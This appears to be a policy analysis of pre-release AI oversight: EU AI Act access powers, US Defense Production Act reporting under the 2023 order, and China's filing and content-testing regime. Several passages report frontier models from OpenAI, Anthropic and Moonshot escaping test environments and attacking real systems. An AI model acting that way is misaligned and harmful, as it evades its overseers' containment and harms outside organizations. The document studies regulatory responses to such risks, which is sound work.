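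The Commission first has to send the provider its preliminary findings. Under the July regulation, the provider then has at least 21 days to respond, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. It can ask for the documents that the findings mention. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can see most of the rest of the file, but they may not show it to their client. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine, so a provider that goes to court risks a larger one.

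The Commission has five years from the infringement to impose a fine. Each request for information or access restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years (longer if a court case intervenes). When setting the amount, the Commission must consider what the company promised under the Code of Practice. This process is too slow to affect a release that is two weeks away, unless the developer changes its plans because of what might follow.

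### Whether the powers apply before release

The Act does not directly specify whether the Commission can use these powers on a model before the developer places it on the market. Articles 91 to 93 all concern the "provider" of a "general-purpose AI model", and the Act defines both terms by reference to the market, which is also what makes Article 52 puzzling.

On a narrow reading, Article 92 therefore does not cover unreleased models, and the Act does not require a developer to hand over a checkpoint of one. The IAPP guide's view that the Act does not cover models in development supports this reading.

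The case for a broader reading starts from the Commission's view that Article 52 covers models still on their way to the market. It would be strange if the same two terms covered those models in Article 52 but excluded them in Article 92. The Commission clearly favors the broader reading. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, defended the Act on the grounds that its rules cover a model's whole life cycle. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) also reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release, though it is a news report and not a legal analysis.

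The interim measures in the July regulation also fit the broader reading, because an order that keeps a model off the market is most useful before launch. But this is weak evidence of what the Act means, because the Commission wrote the regulation itself and a provider also "makes available" a model each time it supplies a new customer after launch.

The broader reading seems much stronger for a model that a company has notified and plans to sell in Europe than for one it has no plans to offer there. The Commission may be able to partly avoid this problem, since the largest developers already have models on the EU market and are providers on any reading. Article 91 lets it ask for information about "compliance of the provider", so it could probably ask such a company how its safety framework will apply to its next model. Asking for the next model's weights would be harder to justify, because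 Article 92 covers access to the particular model under evaluation.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August, on August 29 according to Mondaq and on August 24 according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. One group of requests covered security, testing by outside evaluators and the monitoring of models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor taken part in the informal talks. According to Mätzler, providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

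The documents were titled "Simple request for information", which could be misleading. Mondaq explains that a company may ignore a "simple" request when the AI Office is supervising AI systems, meaning products built on models. Article 91 has no such voluntary version for models, and a provider that does not answer can be fined.

By October 11 the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, according to Arab48. On November 6, the AI Office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about cases in which their models had escaped from test environments and attacked other organizations. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Virkkunen as saying that the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture. It wanted to know how many incidents there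 had been and which had happened in Europe. She also said that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. If so, better reporting rules can solve only part of the problem, because developers cannot report incidents they haven't noticed.

Investing.com's *EU will offenbar formelle Untersuchungen gegen OpenAI und Anthropic einleiten*, which summarizes a Bloomberg report, reports that the Commission plans to open formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly not until January 2027. It dates the Commission's questions about the incidents to October. A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had so far only sent requests for information and was examining the replies. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public record of an evaluation under Article 92, a measure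 under Article 93 or a fine.

Such an investigation could also test whether the Act applies before release. The models escaped during internal tests, and the Act exempts research. According to the Bloomberg report, the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks properly in internal research. The companies would presumably reply that the exemption covers this kind of work, and a court might then have to decide what counts as research under the Act.

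### Claude Mythos Preview

European officials wanted access to Claude Mythos Preview from the moment Anthropic announced it in April 2026, but they had very little information about it at first. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that Politico contacted eight national cybersecurity agencies, and only Germany's confirmed it was in talks with Anthropic. That agency had not been able to test the model, although the British government had. The AI Office was in regular contact with Anthropic under the Code of Practice, but the question of whether those talks covered Mythos or had led to access went unanswered. There also seems to be no public statement on whether Anthropic had sent a notice about the model.

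In May the Commission sent officials to San Francisco to seek access for European organizations, according to TechRadar's *EU to talk with Anthropic over access to Mythos AI Model*. At the time, the White House had blocked Anthropic from sharing the model more widely. Late that month Anthropic offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The two sides still had to agree on terms, including how much Anthropic could see of European systems while ENISA used the model, according to Mediafax's *Anthropic oferă UE acces la Mythos*. In June a US export order interrupted the process and cut ENISA off, according to *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026).

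ENISA got access in September to a later model, Claude Mythos 5. Selected partners had already been using it for three months, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that the agreement did not include the newest version, Mythos 5.1. ENISA is also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l'UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

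This case is a poor test of the Commission's powers because the Commission had none for almost four months after the announcement. It gained them on August 2, and ENISA was testing Mythos 5 less than six weeks later, but there is no sign that the Commission invoked Article 92. Its spokesperson credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic. The threat of a formal request may have helped in the final weeks, but the talks were already far along, and the easing of the US restrictions is a simpler explanation.

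The Commission would also have had trouble using Article 92 for Mythos Preview if the powers had applied in April. In June Mediafax described the British government as the only known recipient outside the United States. Anthropic could therefore have argued that it had never placed the model on the EU market, although some of its partners, such as Microsoft and Apple, do a lot of business there. The US restrictions also raise a problem that Article 101 does not address, because the EU could fine a company for refusing access that its own government had forbidden. The Commission would have to consider that when deciding whether the company was at fault and what fine would be proportionate.

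### Who would do the testing

ENISA, the agency that got access to Mythos 5, works on cybersecurity and does not supervise AI developers. The AI Office would need its own testers, or experts it had appointed, to run an Article 92 evaluation. Weights and source code are of little use to an authority without people and computers to examine them.

The Commission has begun to recruit that expertise. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that the Commission named Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as lead scientific adviser. Mätzler says the role supports model testing and evaluation. The scientific panel also advises on evaluation methods, and the July regulation lets the Commission appoint panel members as evaluators without a call for applications. Insiders can also report problems to the AI Office through a whistleblower tool, which could be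 valuable for unreleased models because few people outside a company know about them.

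## The 2023 US order and reporting under the Defense Production Act

The United States had a reporting duty before the EU's duty applied. President Biden created it in Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. The Commerce Department then sent developers one mandatory survey and proposed a detailed rule, but it had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, and it never did. The US duty covered any company that was developing a large model or showed an intent to develop one, so it avoided the EU's question of whether a developer counts as a "provider" before release.

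### What the order required

Section 4.2 of the order, which the Executive Office of the President's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023) sets out in full, gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports. Developers had to report, on an ongoing basis:

- their current and planned training activities, including how they protected the training process against sophisticated attackers
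- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they protected the weights against theft
- the results of red-team tests, and what they had done to improve those results or otherwise make the model safer

These duties applied to "dual-use foundation models", which the order defined as models with at least tens of billions of parameters, trained on broad data and useful in many contexts. The models also had to perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify to do so. The order's examples of such tasks included helping non-experts make biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, and evading human control through deception. A model still met the definition if its developer added safeguards.

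The order also set an interim threshold of 10^26 operations, to apply until the Commerce Department wrote its own. Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order*, a law firm's note from November 2023, puts the training of GPT-3 at 3.14 × 10^23 operations, about 1/318 of the threshold. The firm also cites a report in Time that an official said the threshold was set so that it would not cover existing models but would probably cover the next generation.

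Models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences, had a threshold of 10^23, a thousand times lower than the general one. A developer with 100 chips of the kind in the earlier EU example, running at the same 40% of peak speed, would reach it in about 29 days. Based on Heim and Koessler's estimate of chip costs, this would cost around $70,000. The lower threshold could therefore apply to a university group or a start-up that the general one would not. It also fits the definition of a dual-use foundation model poorly, because a model trained on protein sequences has not been trained on "broad data" and may have far fewer than tens of billions of parameters. Morrison Foerster suggests that any model above either threshold would automatically be a dual-use foundation model, but that seems doubtful for biological models.

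The order did not settle whether fine-tuning counted toward the reporting threshold of 10^26 operations. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) worried that a developer could stop pre-training just below the threshold and then improve the model through heavy fine-tuning. They proposed counting fine-tuning once it exceeded 15% of the original training compute. A developer that used 9 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 2 × 10^25 for fine-tuning would then have to report, because the fine-tuning compute is 22% of the pre-training compute and the total is 1.1 × 10^26.

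Owners of large computing clusters had a separate duty to report each cluster's existence, location and computing power, even if they never trained a model themselves. The interim definition covered machines in a single data center, linked by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second. The 100,000-chip cluster in the EU example has the same peak speed, so a government that knew where these clusters were would know roughly who could train a model above the threshold within a month.

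The order also told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US cloud companies to report when a foreign customer used their computers to train a very large model. That part relied on the president's emergency economic powers. The reporting requirements for developers and cluster owners relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 Korean War law that lets the president steer private industry for national defense.

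### From the first survey to the proposed rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls and surveys of the defense industry, sent a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, two days before the deadline. It went to companies BIS had identified as developing or planning to develop dual-use foundation models. The Defense Production Act keeps the answers to such surveys confidential unless the president decides that withholding them would harm national defense. There appears to be no public record of which companies received the 2024 survey or what they reported.

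The survey collected information once. On September 11, 2024, BIS published a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024) to make the reporting regular. The rule would have applied to US citizens and permanent residents, companies organized under US law and anyone located in the country. BIS estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models or clusters at the time, all of them well-resourced technology companies.

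Anyone conducting a training run above 10^26 operations, or planning to start one within six months, would have to notify BIS by e-mail. The same would apply to anyone who acquired or planned to acquire a large cluster. Notices would be due each year on January 15, April 15, July 15 and October 15. A notice due on April 15 would cover everything planned until October 15.

BIS would then send questions, though the proposed rule set no deadline for sending them. The company would have 30 calendar days to answer, 14 days to correct an incomplete answer, and seven days to respond to a request for clarification, though it could ask for more time to clarify. The questions had to cover the subjects in the order and could go beyond them, so BIS could have asked for a planned release date. BIS would send its questions routinely, whereas in the EU the AI Office has to decide to send a request for information.

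A company with nothing further to report would have had to confirm that in each of the next seven quarters before it could stop reporting. This would have helped BIS notice when a developer entered or left the reporting group, with little work for the company.

Even with the six-month look-ahead, how much warning BIS received would depend on when the company settled its plans. The table shows two developers with the 100,000-chip cluster, each of which settles its plans 60 days before training and releases the model 120 days after training starts. It assumes that the rule is in force, BIS sends its questions on the day it receives a notice, and the developer takes the full 30 days to answer.

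| Step | Plans settled March 2 | Plans settled April 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Training starts | May 1 | June 15 |
| First notice due | April 15, 16 days before training | July 15, 30 days into training |
| First answers due | May 15 | August 14 |
| Second notice due | July 15 | October 15, two days after release |
| Second answers due | August 14, 15 days before release | November 14, a month after release |
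| Release | August 29 | October 13 |

The developer that settles its plans in March notifies BIS before training starts and must answer a second set of questions two weeks before release, when it should have test results to share. The developer that settles its plans in April notifies BIS a month into training, about when the run passes 10^26 operations. BIS then gets only one set of answers before release, two months ahead and possibly before the developer has finished testing. A shorter reporting interval, or a separate notice before release, would have reduced this difference. BIS asked for comments on the quarterly schedule.

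BIS also asked for comments on its thresholds and on how to store such sensitive information, with a deadline of October 11, 2024. It had already raised the network speed in the cluster definition from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the requirement that the machines sit in one data center, so a cluster spread over several buildings might have counted. It had also moved biological models to a separate survey and specified that "training" includes fine-tuning. But since the trigger was a "training run" above 10^26, a company could still have argued that pre-training and fine-tuning were two runs.

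Morrison Foerster predicted in 2023 that some companies would build models and clusters just under the thresholds, especially if they did not want to share sensitive information with the government. It compared this to Nvidia designing chips to fall just below US export limits. AI companies probably had less incentive than Nvidia to do this, because they would have to accept a less capable model just to avoid a confidential questionnaire. BIS estimated that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year for all respondents together, or about 333 hours each if there were 15.

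The penalties were small too. The proposed rule specified no amount, so the general penalties of the Defense Production Act would presumably have applied. *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), a report by the Congressional Research Service, gives the maximum fine for refusing to provide information as $10,000. That is about 0.014% of Heim and Koessler's $70 million estimate for the chips in a run of 10^26 operations, and far less than the EU's maximum of 3% of turnover. The fine itself would hardly have deterred anyone, though companies that sell to the US government have other reasons to answer its questions.

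### Test results without a right to test

The order required developers to give the government test results but did not let the government run tests itself. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had written guidance on red-teaming, a developer had to report the results of any red-team tests it had conducted on four subjects: biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself. Section 4.2 did not require the developer to conduct these tests, so a company that had never checked whether its model could help someone make a pathogen could have truthfully reported that it had no results.

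Once NIST had issued its guidance, developers would have had to report results from tests based on it. That could have made companies' results easier to compare, but each company would still have chosen its testers and written its own report. The government would have received notice and documents, with no access to the model, no waiting period and no power to block a release. Government testers who used unreleased models during this period did so instead under agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed voluntarily in 2024.

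The Defense Production Act may grant more authority than the order used. It lets the president "make such inspection of the books, records, and other writings, premises or property" of any person when necessary or appropriate to administer the Act. A model's weights are plausibly a company's property, and running tests on them is arguably inspection. The counterargument is that Congress wrote these words for ledgers and factories, and that operating a model for weeks is different from examining an asset. The order and the proposed rule did not rely on this wording, so the question never came up.

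BIS said the information would help officials decide whether to stimulate the development of certain models, which models the military could rely on, and which were secure enough to build into defense products. Officials would use reports of dangerous capabilities to judge whether the government needed to invest in defenses or ensure that safeguards were in place against theft and misuse. Inside Government Contracts, a blog by the law firm Covington, told government contractors that officials might use the answers to pick models for defense work. The reports could therefore also have helped developers sell their models for that work.

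None of these uses involves telling a developer to change or delay a model. Officials who read an alarming report could have called the company, warned other agencies or looked for authority to act under another law. The reports on weight security could still have been useful, because a government that knows a company guards its weights poorly can offer help before anyone steals them.

### Which models crossed the threshold

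No publicly known model had crossed 10^26 operations by December 30, 2024, three weeks before the order ended, according to Pistillo and Villalobos. They relied on a list kept by the research group Epoch AI, which showed around 20 models above the EU's threshold of 10^25. BIS wrote in September 2024 that the order's threshold exceeded the compute used to train "all or virtually all models in use".

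Companies could still have had something to report, because the duty covered plans and they were already preparing larger runs. Some models that came out in early 2025 must also have been in training while the order stood, and a public list would not show them until their release. But the duty to report test results may have applied to very few finished models, possibly none. The order therefore gives almost no evidence about whether these test reports would have changed a release.

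The revocation ended the Commerce Department's instruction to collect the reports, and BIS never issued a final rule. But the revocation did not change the Defense Production Act, so a later president could try again to require reports using the Act's power to collect information.

### Whether the president had the power

Executive orders usually direct government officials. As Morrison Foerster points out, a president needs a power from the Constitution or Congress to place duties on private companies. Biden relied on section 4555 of title 50 of the US Code, which lets the president obtain information and require reports from any person "as may be necessary or appropriate, in his discretion", to administer or enforce the Defense Production Act. Congress specified that this power includes collecting information for studies of whether US industry can support national defense. The president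 delegated the power to the Commerce Department, which passed it on to BIS.

BIS based its case on that provision. Makers of aircraft, missile launchers, signals-intelligence equipment and cybersecurity software already use AI models. BIS reasoned that if the defense industry needs these models, the government has to know how many companies can build them and whether the models are reliable and well protected. It also has to know what adversaries could do with them, since that affects which defenses the industry must supply. The Act's broad definition of national defense helps this argument because it covers homeland security, emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure as well as military programs.

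The last step in that argument is the weakest. A study of the defense industry would normally examine what companies can produce and where their supplies might run short. Whether a chatbot helps an amateur grow a virus is mainly a question about public safety. BIS could reply that the answer affects how much the country must spend on defenses against biological attacks, but by that reasoning almost any dangerous product would belong in an industry study. The quarterly reports, which had no end date, also looked more like continuing supervision than a study.

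The fullest argument against the order comes from Ashley Mehra, a Yale law student writing for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University. In *Executive Orders on AI*, Mehra (2025) concedes that the wording is broad enough to give the president significant discretion over reporting. But that discretion extends only to administering the Act, which Mehra reads as a way to ensure the country has the goods and services it needs for national defense. Presidents have used it to expand mining, speed up vaccine production and order ventilators. AI is not in short supply, and most of the dangers the order described had not happened yet. Mehra therefore sees the reports as groundwork for future regulation.

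Mehra also expects courts to look for a real connection between an order and its statute. In the leading example, *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, a federal appeals court reviewed an order that President Clinton issued under a law on government purchasing, and rejected the idea that a president may do anything that could bring some benefit under the law. A court might also apply the major questions doctrine, under which judges hesitate to find that Congress granted a power of great economic or political significance without clearly saying so.

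Mehra's criticism that the order rests on vague concerns about fraud, discrimination, bias and the labeling of AI content is less convincing on a close reading. Those phrases come from the order's opening sections, which set out goals for the whole government. Section 4.2, which contains the reporting duty, mentions national defense and critical infrastructure, and the test results it lists concern weapons, hacking, influence operations and self-copying models. A judge who looked only at the reporting duty would find a much closer link to security than Mehra describes.

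The major questions argument also depends on how large the burden was. Mehra had no cost figures but thought the disclosures and possible delays could be expensive. BIS estimated that reporting would take the whole industry 5,000 hours a year, a direct cost of $2.5 million even at $500 an hour. The duty did not delay any release either. The political significance is harder to dismiss, since legislators in 45 states introduced 694 AI bills in 2024, according to Mehra. But the duty was a confidential questionnaire for at most 15 companies, which is a modest requirement to treat as a major question.

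Mehra's view of the statute would also rule out uses that have nothing to do with AI, including Trump's use of the Act to keep meat-processing plants open during the pandemic and Biden's use of it to speed up baby formula production. Mehra accepts this and considers both overreach. A court might be more reluctant to narrow the law because presidents of both parties have used it broadly for years.

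BIS probably had the better case for asking about training plans, the security of model weights and models' cyber abilities, since all three bear directly on what the military and critical infrastructure can safely use. Questions about influence operations, or a catch-all about any "activities or risks", would have been easier to attack.

No court ruled on the matter because nobody seems to have brought it to court. A proposed rule is not binding, so companies had nothing to challenge until BIS made it final. The 2024 survey was binding, and a company could have forced a ruling by refusing to answer, but there appears to be no record of a refusal or a fine. The likely recipients had little reason to fight, because the answers were confidential and many leading developers had already promised the White House that they would voluntarily disclose safety information. Trump's promise to repeal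 the order also gave any company considering a lawsuit a reason to wait.

### Whether the statute could support such a duty today

The main practical difficulty is that the power to require information is temporary. Most of the Defense Production Act expires unless Congress extends it, which it has done at least 53 times since 1950. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists four provisions that do not expire, and section 4555 is not one of them. The Act lapsed in October and November 2025, before Congress extended it to January 30, 2026. If the BIS rule had been in force, the notice due on October 15, 2025 would have fallen during the lapse, when the government had no power under section 4555 to require it.

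Congress then moved the expiry date to September 30, 2026, according to an update of the same briefing, the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). A stopgap spending law seems to have extended the Act again. The bill text from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) includes a section extending the Act, and the sections around it run to December 11, 2026. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* gives the same date for the funding in the law, which Trump signed in early September. The information power is therefore probably in force in early December 2026, but it may lapse within days if Congress does not act.

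The government still uses the Act. CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* describes an October 2026 plan to spend $150 million on fuel production under the Act. In November, the Pentagon announced that BIS would survey about 500 manufacturers on 3D printing for defense, according to Newsroom America. BIS had planned to collect the AI reports under its existing paperwork clearance for industry surveys, so it could probably start a new survey of AI developers quickly if a president or the Commerce Department wanted one.

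A new order would have a better chance in court if, as Mehra advises, it showed a concrete connection to national defense, named specific threats and tied each demand to a defense need. Mehra thinks courts would probably defer to an order that made AI companies disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries. Such an order could also cite much better evidence than Biden's could. In 2023 the danger that a model would find and exploit software flaws on its own was largely a forecast, but by 2026 Claude Mythos Preview had made it concrete.

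Congress could remove some of the doubt by passing the DPA Modernization Act of 2026. The bill would extend the DPA to September 2031, raise the maximum fine for withholding information to $100,000, and create a subcommittee to study how emerging technologies, including AI, affect national defense. The subcommittee provision would not create a reporting duty, but it would make it harder to argue that AI lies outside the DPA's purpose. A House committee approved the bill 41–0 in April 2026, but by mid-August nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate.

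Even if the reporting duty were legally secure, requiring a developer to wait before release would almost certainly need another law. A president could probably use the Act to learn about a training run and read the developer's test results, and could perhaps try to use its inspection clause to examine the model. The Act's other main powers let the government put its own contracts first and pay companies to expand production, and neither is an obvious way to hold back a model that a company wants to sell.

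## China's filing and testing before public launch

In China, officials test a generative AI service before the public can use it, a step that neither Article 52 of the EU's AI Act nor the 2023 US order included. The Chinese duty also has a different trigger, the kind of service a company offers rather than training compute, so it can cover a small model in a public chatbot and miss a huge model used only inside the company.

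The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also polices online content, and its provincial offices oversee filing and testing. The CAC relies on the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which it issued with other government bodies in July 2023 and which took effect on August 15.

### Which services have to file

The Measures cover services that offer generated text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in China. Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing if the service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities", which roughly means that it could influence what many people think or get them to act together. In practice, officials generally applied this requirement to all public-facing generative AI, according to *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a Bit Wise study based on interviews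 with Chinese lawyers in spring 2024.

According to the Library of Congress (2023), the April 2023 draft would have required providers to apply for a security assessment before offering any generative AI service to the public. Article 17 of the final version doesn't specify timing. It refers to a 2022 regulation on recommendation algorithms (the software that decides which videos or news a user sees), which lets companies file within ten working days after the service starts. In practice, companies file before launch because officials test the service and issue a filing number only if it passes.

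### Algorithm filing, service filing and registration

Chinese companies deal with three procedures that are easy to confuse. The oldest is algorithm filing, which began in 2022 with recommendation algorithms. Han Kun's *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), a law firm's overview of Chinese AI rules, explains that a 2023 regulation extended it to "deep synthesis", software that generates text, voices, images or virtual people. The lawyers Bit Wise interviewed regarded algorithm filing as largely a formality.

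After the Measures took effect, the CAC added a separate filing for generative AI services, often called "large model filing". Companies whose product only calls a model that has already passed can use a shorter procedure called registration. The table is based on the CAC's notices and *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide from the Guangzhou city government.

| | Algorithm filing | Service filing | Registration |
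|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Providers of recommendation or deep-synthesis algorithms that can influence public opinion | Providers of public generative AI services | Providers whose service calls a filed model, for instance through an API |
| Where | The CAC's online system | Provincial office, then the national CAC | Provincial office |
| Safety report | Self-assessment of the algorithm | Full safety assessment | None |
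| Result | Filing number | Filing number | Launch number |

According to *What is China's AIGC Filing?* (Sabio, 2026), a guide for foreign companies entering the Chinese market, a company that fine-tunes a filed model or runs it on its own servers needs a full service filing. Some services therefore have to go through the whole process even though their developers did very little training.

### How an application proceeds

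The company starts by getting a form from its provincial cyberspace office. In Shanghai, which has the status of a province, that is the municipal office, as Mok (2024), in *Announcement on Accepting the Record Filing of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, notes. Under the Guangzhou guide, the company then tests its own service and submits the form with:

- its safety assessment report
- the user agreement and privacy policy
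- the rules its staff follow when labeling training data
- the list of keywords it blocks and its test questions
- technical details of its API, and test accounts for the officials

Some of these test accounts have the company's extra content filters and some don't. Officials can therefore see what the model produces without the filters, although its safety training still affects its answers. The European Commission can request similar access, but in China it is a routine part of every application.

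The provincial office reviews the documents and tests the service. If it isn't satisfied, the company revises its paperwork or adjusts the model and applies again. Otherwise the office forwards the application to the national CAC, which does its own review of the documents and the technology. A company that fails at this stage has to start the filing again. Some of the lawyers told Bit Wise that the CAC had outsourced testing to other organizations, but could not say which ones.

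The guide sets no deadline for either decision, and there are no official figures on how long applications take. The best evidence is an employee's account of one company in Hangzhou, reported by the Financial Times in July 2024. The company failed the first round without learning why, and passed after months of "guessing and adjusting", according to NBC Chicago. One case does not establish a typical time, and the process may be faster now. But a company cannot reliably plan a launch date if it does not know why it failed.

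### The test questions and pass rates

The company's own assessment follows a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on November 1, 2025. It builds on a technical document from February 2024 that already called for companies to submit an assessment report when they file. The "T" in the number marks the standard as recommended, but companies that must file have a strong reason to follow it because its introduction lists filing and registration among the work it supports. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, has published an English translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026).

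The standard lists 31 risks. Eight are breaches of what it calls socialist core values, including inciting people to overthrow the state, harming the national image, and promoting terrorism, violence or pornography. Nine concern discrimination, and the rest cover commercial violations, individual rights and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

A company needs at least 2,000 test questions, including at least 50 on each of the first 17 risks and 20 on each of the others. These minimums add up to 1,130, so the company can choose the subjects of the remaining 870. It has to update the collection every month.

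Testers then draw at least 1,000 questions at random, and at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. People check one sample, and software checks another. The 90% pass rate applies to the whole sample, not to each risk. If 50 of a company's 2,000 questions are about promoting terrorism, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 25 of them. A model that failed all 25 would still score 97.5% if it answered everything else acceptably.

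A chatbot could do well on that test by refusing to answer anything sensitive, so the standard also measures refusals. The company writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer, and testers draw at least 300 from each group. If they draw 300, the model must refuse at least 285 of the first group and no more than 15 of the second. The questions it should answer include some about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a general-purpose chatbot cannot pass by avoiding Chinese politics altogether.

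The standard also bars companies from using a source of training data if more than 5% of a sample from it contains illegal or "unhealthy" material. Companies must keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords and update it weekly.

Officials also run their own tests, using questions the CAC does not publish, and a company that meets every numerical threshold in the standard can still fail them. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2* quotes the Financial Times as reporting that ByteDance, Alibaba, Moonshot and 01.AI had to take part in a review in which officials put large batches of questions to the models, many of them about politically sensitive subjects and President Xi Jinping. The Decoder's *China orders AI companies to align their models with socialist values* reports that officials also examined training data and safety procedures.

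### Whether filing amounts to approval

The Chinese word for filing, *bei'an*, suggests that a company only has to put something on record. Bit Wise quotes two scholars of Chinese AI policy who disagree about whether the process requires more than that. Angela Huyue Zhang cites lawyers who observed that many companies merely register their security assessments with local offices and do not need a license. Matt Sheehan argues that officials turned the process into something like licensing by withholding acceptance until a model satisfied them.

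The evidence favors Sheehan, at least for services open to the public. The Guangzhou guide is the strongest evidence because it is an official description of a process with two rounds of tests that a service can fail. The Hangzhou company's experience matches it. Zhang's lawyers may have been describing algorithm filing or the simpler procedure for apps that call a filed model, but this is a guess.

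Chinese authorities pursue services that launch without filing. In July 2023 a major app store removed nearly 100 ChatGPT-related apps, telling developers that they lacked the required permits, according to Han Kun's 2023 analysis of the filing rules. A national campaign in 2025 targeted unfiled models, among other abuses of AI. As part of that campaign, platforms in Shanghai had taken down more than 2,700 rule-breaking AI agents by June, according to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*. By July 2026 the CAC had acted against over 14,000 AI products in another campaign, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). The last two figures don't show how many products were targeted for not filing.

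The CAC publishes only successful filings, so nobody outside it knows how often the process stops a service for good. One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company can't really fail, because it can always adjust its model and try again. The news outlet 36Kr counted 305 Chinese models in May 2024, of which about 45% had filed. The other 55% is not a rejection rate, because academic institutions had developed 60 of the 305 models and may never have wanted to offer them to the public.

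### Dangerous capabilities, open weights and business use

The standard tests what a model is willing to write, not whether it could break into a computer network, help someone make a biological weapon or escape from a test environment. Instructions for an attack would presumably count as prohibited content, but one such answer would be only one of the 100 failures the standard allows in a sample of 1,000. Officials might test for more in private, though everyone Bit Wise interviewed expected content to be the main concern.

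Nothing in the standard's question bank is designed to detect hacking ability, and this gap matters more as Chinese models get better at hacking. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Moonshot's Kimi K3 broke out of a test environment run by UK AISI.

Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'* reports that a Chinese policy from May 2026 requires developers of AI agents to get better at detecting and blocking improper behavior. In September, Wang Lihong, a senior official at the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), called for vigilance about frontier models that escape test environments and attack real systems. The government is also drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents. If the CAC made that standard part of filing, the filing tests could start to cover dangerous capabilities.

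Open-weight models fit the rules poorly because the Measures regulate services. A developer that publishes weights for download is arguably not providing a service that generates content for the public. A company that builds a public chatbot on those weights clearly is providing one and has to file, but by then anyone can have a copy of the model. Most leading Chinese developers also run their own chatbots, so their models may go through the tests anyway, but Article 17 does not require them to wait for the result before publishing the weights.

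According to Sabio, the regime generally does not cover internal research or tools used only by a company's own employees, so the CAC has no routine notice of internal deployment. It is less clear whether the regime covers services sold to other businesses. The standard's definition of a service provider includes companies that offer a model through an API, and people in the industry told Bit Wise that officials had applied the regime to some products meant only for business customers. Bit Wise also suggests that companies may launch abroad while they wait for a decision in China.

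### The numbers, and what changed in 2025 and 2026

The latest official count comes from the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The earlier figures in the table are from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), TMTPost's *国家网信办：截至6月30日，累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) and ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026).

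| Date | Services filed | Applications registered |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| June 30, 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| End of August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| October 31, 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The CAC accepted 497 filings in the first ten months of 2026, more than the 446 in all of 2025. According to ABC Color, these are not counts of models or companies. The CAC publishes a list of the services, and each service must display its filing number to users, so outsiders can check whether a chatbot has filed. The EU has not published a comparable list.

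Of the 133 services that filed in September and October 2026, three run on the phone itself and one is designed to simulate human interaction. Rules for human-like services took effect in July 2026, and the CAC announced the first seven filings for on-phone services the same month. It is hard for a regulator to monitor what an on-phone model writes because the model can work offline. The national standard requires on-phone services to check their output on the device and update their keyword lists when the phone reconnects.

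Officials pay less attention to new versions of a filed model. The standard requires companies to repeat their own safety assessment after an important update, but officials aren't involved. The CAC recorded only one change to an existing filing in those two months. Officials could have reviewed more updates than that, since some developers may file a new version as a new service.

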